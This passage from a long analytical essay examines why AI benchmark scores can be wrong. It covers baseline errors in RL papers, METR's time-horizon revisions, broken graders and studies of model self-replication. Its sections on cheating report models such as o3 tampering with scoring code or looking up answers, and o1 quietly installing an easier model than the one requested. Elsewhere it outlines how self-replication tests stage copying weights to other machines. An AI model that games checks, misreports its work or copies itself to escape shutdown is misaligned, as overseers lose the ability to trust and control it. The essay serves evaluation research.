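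FrontierMath's wrong answer keys had lowered all models' scores by a similar factor, so the rankings stayed much the same after the repair. On MATH-Hard, that factor depended on how each model wrote its answers, so the rankings changed a lot. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the maths ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models climbed 200 places or more. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard.

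The leaderboard presented the result as a maths score, but it underestimated the maths ability of models that ignored five examples of the required format. Ignoring the examples is still a failure, and it may matter to a customer whose software depends on a fixed format.

### When the starting score is too low

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, usually for a correct final answer. Several popular papers in 2025 reported that this greatly improved small models' mathematics, even with a single training problem or with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They found that most had reported much lower scores for the models before this training than other testers had found. In quite a few cases,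 the model's score after training was lower than the original model's score when that model was tested properly.

They blame ordinary test settings, such as the answer format, the parser, the temperature, the output limit and the lack of examples in the prompt. These faults matter more for an untrained model, since training can teach a model to answer in whatever format the test expects. If faulty measurement costs the untrained model b points and the trained model c points, then

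reported gain = real gain + b − c.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It put the untrained model's score at about 49%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested many models under standardised conditions and got 64.3% for the same model. This table shows the gains that *Spurious Rewards* reported and what remains of them if the model started at 64.3%:

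| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | about 14 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| The right format | 16.4 | about 1 |

In the last row, rewarding only the format added 16.4 points, close to the 15-point gap between the two baselines. This fits the idea that the untrained model could already solve those problems and lost the points because of how it wrote its answers.

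The right-hand column rests on the assumption that better testing would not have raised the trained models' scores as well. In the LessWrong discussion of the critique, a reader objected that a better test setup might add 15 points to every score, in which case b and c would be equal and the reported gains would be right. The critics agreed that somebody should ideally test all the models in one setup, but as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They also cited two other papers that had measured the untrained model at 63.6% and 64.8%. It is therefore well established that the reported baseline was too low, but the size of the real gain is still uncertain. In the end, the reader thought the papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, which seems fair.

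Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 by training it on one problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model before this training at 51.7%, give or take 5.5 points. With that baseline, the gain is about 22 points instead of about 38.

One of the training problems that worked well concerns wind pressure on a sail. Before training, the model gave the correct answer, about 12.7, in 57.8% of its attempts, but the answer key had 12.8. The model can hardly have learned much new mathematics from a problem that it usually got right and for which training rewarded a slightly wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also got a gain of 27.4 points without any reward, by training the model only to vary its output more. They attribute a large part of such gains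 to the model fixing its answer format, though they think training on some problems, including this one, does more than fix the format.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation for the surprising gains: Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during its original training. They found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on new problems that could not have leaked. Both explanations could be partly right. If the test problems did leak, 64.3% is still the better measurement of the untrained model's score, but some of that score comes from memorization.

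Reinforcement learning seems to help these models somewhat. Hochlehnert and colleagues found real improvements in Qwen2.5-Math models, but little or no significant gain in models that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. They warn that many papers on reinforcement learning rely on contests of 30 or 40 questions, where one extra correct answer adds about 3 percentage points and repeating the test can change the score by 5 to 15.

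### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the human task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It is not how long the model can work, since models are usually much faster than people. Calculating it is much more involved than calculating a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out a certain kind of file from a list, take a person about a second, and the longest take around 30 hours. The paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

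METR's researchers time skilled people on the tasks, or estimate the time if nobody has completed the task under timed conditions. They then run the model several times on each task and fit a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely.

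For example, suppose h is 120 minutes and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. If METR later found that people needed twice as long for every task, h would double to 240 minutes, even though the model had solved no additional tasks.

### The revision of January 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and changed the description, the human time or both for another 53. It also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute. These are some of the old and new horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

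| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the new software. Its evidence is a set of cross-checks in which it ran some models on both sets of tasks in both programs. For o3, the horizons in minutes were:

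| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

Changing the tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. Changing the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. The software can't have caused the fall in the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

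The software affected the result for GPT-4o, whose horizon on the old tasks was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 performed slightly better with Vivaria's scaffold, although its later comparison with the companies' own scaffolds found no clear difference. METR did not report a cross-check for GPT-5, the model whose horizon rose most.

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs, and they are wide because the results depend heavily on which tasks are included. One of the original paper's main authors wrote on METR's website that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The added long tasks narrowed Opus 4.5's interval, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

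Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals. The new estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, just below the old lower bound of 4.0. The 57% drop in its estimate may still reflect only a small change in performance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so a few more failures in that range can change the estimated horizon a lot.

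### A mistake in the curve

METR corrected a different kind of error on 3 March 2026. Its curve-fitting program had included regularisation, a penalty that in this case discouraged steep curves and made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of METR's tasks, so its curve drops to 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR found that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, which was 14.5 hours in February according to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

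Even the corrected estimate depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

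Most of the alternatives that METR tried lowered the recent horizons, but one outside analysis found an adjustment that raises them. METR's human times come only from people who finished the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also accounted for failed human attempts, which made the tasks count as longer and raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress changed much less, with doubling times moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

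### The figures of November 2026

The tasks were becoming too easy to measure what the models could do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and calls the benchmark nearly saturated. In May, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR introduced longer and harder tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

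The update also includes work that a program can't easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of all the tasks that take a professional 27 hours.

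### Underestimates or a changed yardstick?

In March, METR corrected a faulty calculation that had overestimated the strongest models. The tasks and the models' answers stayed the same.

The January revision is harder to classify because it combined repairs with new tasks. METR changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or models could easily pass them by cheating. Such repairs can raise the results of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which fits GPT-5's rise and GPT-4's fall. But METR thinks the added tasks differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, which could produce the same pattern without any earlier mistake.

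METR has not reported how much the repairs alone raised GPT-5's horizon, but an earlier check allows a rough guess. When METR excluded seven faulty tasks in November 2025, the horizon rose by about 28%. The same increase would take it from 138 minutes to about 177, half of the way to 214. If the January revision fixed the same faults, about half of GPT-5's rise corrects an underestimate, and the rest comes from new tasks, new software and chance.

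The new tasks also make comparisons with the November figures harder. The rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 27 hours for the best public models reflects both real progress and the change of tasks. Separating the two would require running Opus 4.6 on the new tasks.

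## When a higher score does not show an underestimate

The rise in METR's time horizons from 12 to 27 hours doesn't show that the first figure was too low, because both the models and the tasks had changed. Many other before-and-after comparisons fail for reasons that a reader can find by asking a few questions:

| What may explain the higher score | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Did the testers use the same release of the same model both times? | XBOW's 79% with GPT-5, against 55% with Claude and Gemini models |
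| Different tasks | Do both scores cover exactly the same tasks? | GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, against 7.8% on the semi-private ones |
| Tuning on the test | Did the testers settle on the setup before seeing results on these tasks? | Harnesses tuned to known ARC-AGI-3 games |
| A tool or a person doing the decisive part | How well does the setup do with a much weaker model, or with none? | The program that scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves |
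| Cheating | Has anybody read the successful attempts? | Models that copied fixes from saved project histories on SWE-Bench Pro |
| A faulty grader | What does an empty or nonsensical answer score? | The unintended crash in CyberSecEval 2 |

Testers can tune on the test without meaning to. Suppose a benchmark has 45 tasks, a model has a 40% chance of solving each one, and a tester tries 20 prompts that are all equally good. The scores will typically vary by about 7 points from run to run, and the best of the 20 will average about 54%. If the tester reports only the best score, the model will seem to have gained 14 points, but the same prompt would score around 40% if run again.

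Testing a weaker model with the same help helps to show whether a higher score came from the model or from the help. Naptime's tools greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on the buffer overflow tasks but hardly changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so the tools were not solving the tasks by themselves. The chess test that gave Claude Opus a list of legal moves does worse on this check, because a program that picks from the list at random makes a legal move every time, compared with Claude's 73%.

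### Passing by doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returns empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in the benchmark tau-bench, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. In these tasks, a simulated customer asks for changes to bookings. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. For these requests, the grader checks only that the bookings stayed the same, so an agent that does nothing passes.

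If a new scaffold had crashed at the start of every task and the harness had recorded each crash as an empty answer, the GPT-4o agent's score would have gone up by 3 points.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks and seven had faults in their grading. These are some of the errors, including one benchmark that they helped to repair during its development:

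| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| tau-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (hacking websites) | The grader looked for signs of one kind of attack without checking that it had worked | 32.5 points too high |
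| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests covered too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Lenient text matching and an unreliable AI grader | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

These figures measure different things. The 100 points on SWE-Lancer are what an agent could gain by cheating, whereas the 31 points on KernelBench come from rechecking code that an AI system had written. On tau-bench, the fault can't have added 38 points to the GPT-4o agent's score, which was only 35%.

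The OSWorld figure may also be a maximum. Thirteen of the 46 browser tasks (28%) were broken, so the tested agent would have lost the full 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all thirteen.

Most of the errors in the table raised scores, but that doesn't prove such errors are more common. They are easier to demonstrate, because a tester only has to write an agent that does nothing and show that it passes. To show that a score is too low, someone has to repair the tasks and run the model again.

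### Models that cheat

Sometimes a model scores higher by exploiting a fault in the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tampered with scoring code or looked up the answers used to check their work. An early version of o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on METR's main set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was at least 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR thinks the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

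METR normally counts a success obtained by cheating as a failure, and this choice has come to matter a great deal. Counting cheating as success would have raised METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported these estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
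| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

All three rows cover the same model, tasks and runs. The figure that is 24 times higher doesn't mean 11.3 hours was too low, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model can do the task. Checking that the model and tasks are unchanged is therefore not enough to identify an underestimate.

But 11.3 hours may be too low. When a model cheats, testers don't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly, and counting the run as a failure assumes that it couldn't. Excluding these runs avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Closing the loopholes and running the model again would give a better estimate.

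Published scores probably still include some cheating that nobody noticed. When METR compared two ways of detecting cheating in one model's runs, each method missed at least one case that the other caught. Reading the successful attempts may also fail to reveal memorised answers, which were a problem on SWE-bench Verified.

### The dispute over self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers would be hard to shut down, so developers test for related skills. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI tested o1, and both reported that their models failed important parts of the tests. That December, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two weaker, openly available models could already copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine.

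Pan and colleagues wrote that they had mostly followed the companies' methods and changed only how the agent plans. They used a scaffold to instruct the model to list what it still needed to know and to plan three steps ahead. They also instructed it never to give up, which could have mattered because Anthropic had blamed its models' failures partly on a lack of persistence.

But the tasks were very different. One of OpenAI's main tasks was to install another company's model and run it behind a standard interface. Another was to build a web service that gave access to a language model and used the Bitcoin network to check who was using it. o1 failed both, although it did well on smaller steps. In several attempts that seemed successful, it had quietly installed an easier model than the one requested.

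Pan and colleagues asked the model to start a second copy of itself on the same computer. The model began in a folder that already held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the agent's code and the scripts for launching both. The task was harder than OpenAI's in one way, because the copy had to include the whole agent. In three of the ten trials, Llama never identified what copying the whole agent required.

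A second study by the same group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), was closer to the companies' tests. Each model had to log in to a separate machine, move its files there and install missing software. Of 32 models, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. But the prompt gave them the login details for a machine that was ready to use.

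RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers more of what self-replication would take in practice. It has separate tasks for obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one, the model has to get through the identity checks that financial services require. The tests compare as follows:

| | OpenAI's main tasks | Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Pan and colleagues, 2025 | RepliBench |
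|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | o1 | 2 open models | 32 open models | Leading models, 2023 to 2025 |
| Task | Install a different model; build a web service | Start a second copy on the same computer | Start a copy on another machine | Separate tasks for each stage |
| Help | Not fully published | Files and launch scripts | Files, scripts, a machine and login details | Simplified versions of real tasks |
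| Result | Failed | 5 and 9 of 10 trials | 11 models succeeded at least once | Best models over 60% on 11 of 20 tasks |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best RepliBench score rose from below 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B, a weaker model from 2024, had installed copies of itself in nine of ten trials, so their version of that step was probably much easier.

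Even a good RepliBench score doesn't mean a model could complete every stage in sequence. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Pan and colleagues argue that the companies failed to elicit their models' full capabilities. They acknowledge that they can't identify how, because the companies published too little about their scaffolds and tasks. That complaint is fair, but the researchers' tests differed from the companies' in the model, the task, the scaffold and the amount of help. Nobody has reported running Qwen on OpenAI's tasks, or o1 on the researchers' tasks.

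The researchers chose open models because outsiders can't copy the weights of o1 or Gemini. Researchers can still test a closed model by having it install an open one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used this method and found that some 2026 models could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy there, while GPT-5 never could.

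The companies' results were therefore not overturned. At the time, OpenAI's highest risk level required a model to survive profitably and replicate in the wild with minimal instructions, and Pan and colleagues left acquiring resources to future work. GPT-5's failures in 2026 also make it less likely that o1 could have managed the whole process in 2024.

The finding itself still seems sound, since *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for Qwen2.5 72B on a similar task. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the companies' reports that no 2024 model could copy itself even with all the files. These experiments don't show whether a model would copy itself without being told to, a gap that *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) points out in earlier research.

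### Why the known cases can't give a rate

Researchers have more reason to publish a retest that triples a score than one that leaves it unchanged. Suppose they retest 100 low scores and find that ten were badly wrong. If they publish eight of those ten retests and only five of the 90 that changed nothing, then 62% of the published retests (eight of 13) will show a badly wrong score, although the true rate is 10%.

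Testers mostly recheck scores that look too low, as Hugging Face did with Alibaba's models and OpenAI did with its own model on ARC-AGI-3. Companies have much less reason to recheck scores that make their models look good, so the retested scores are not a random sample.

Some attempts to raise a score have failed. While testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for ways it might be badly underestimating the model. It tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold that summarises older history. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold, and the time horizon with Codex was below one hour. METR could not use exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough. A later METR comparison of scaffolds, including Claude Code, found no clear difference.

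These failures are good evidence that changing the scaffold doesn't always raise scores, but they don't rule out that another scaffold would have raised METR's. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result takes up only a few paragraphs of a long risk assessment, so people who collect surprising results could easily miss it.

Regular comparisons avoid some of this selection. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked how the strongest models do on SWE-bench with a basic scaffold and with the best one from outside developers. The better scaffold helped most in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, but the institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy. Because it uses the best of many scaffolds, the comparison is also weak evidence of how far a typical score could rise.

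Measuring how often low scores are wrong would require picking low scores at random, putting the same effort into raising each one, and publishing every result. Hugging Face came closest when it rescored every model on its leaderboard, though it corrected only one kind of fault. The average gain was far smaller than the largest gains.
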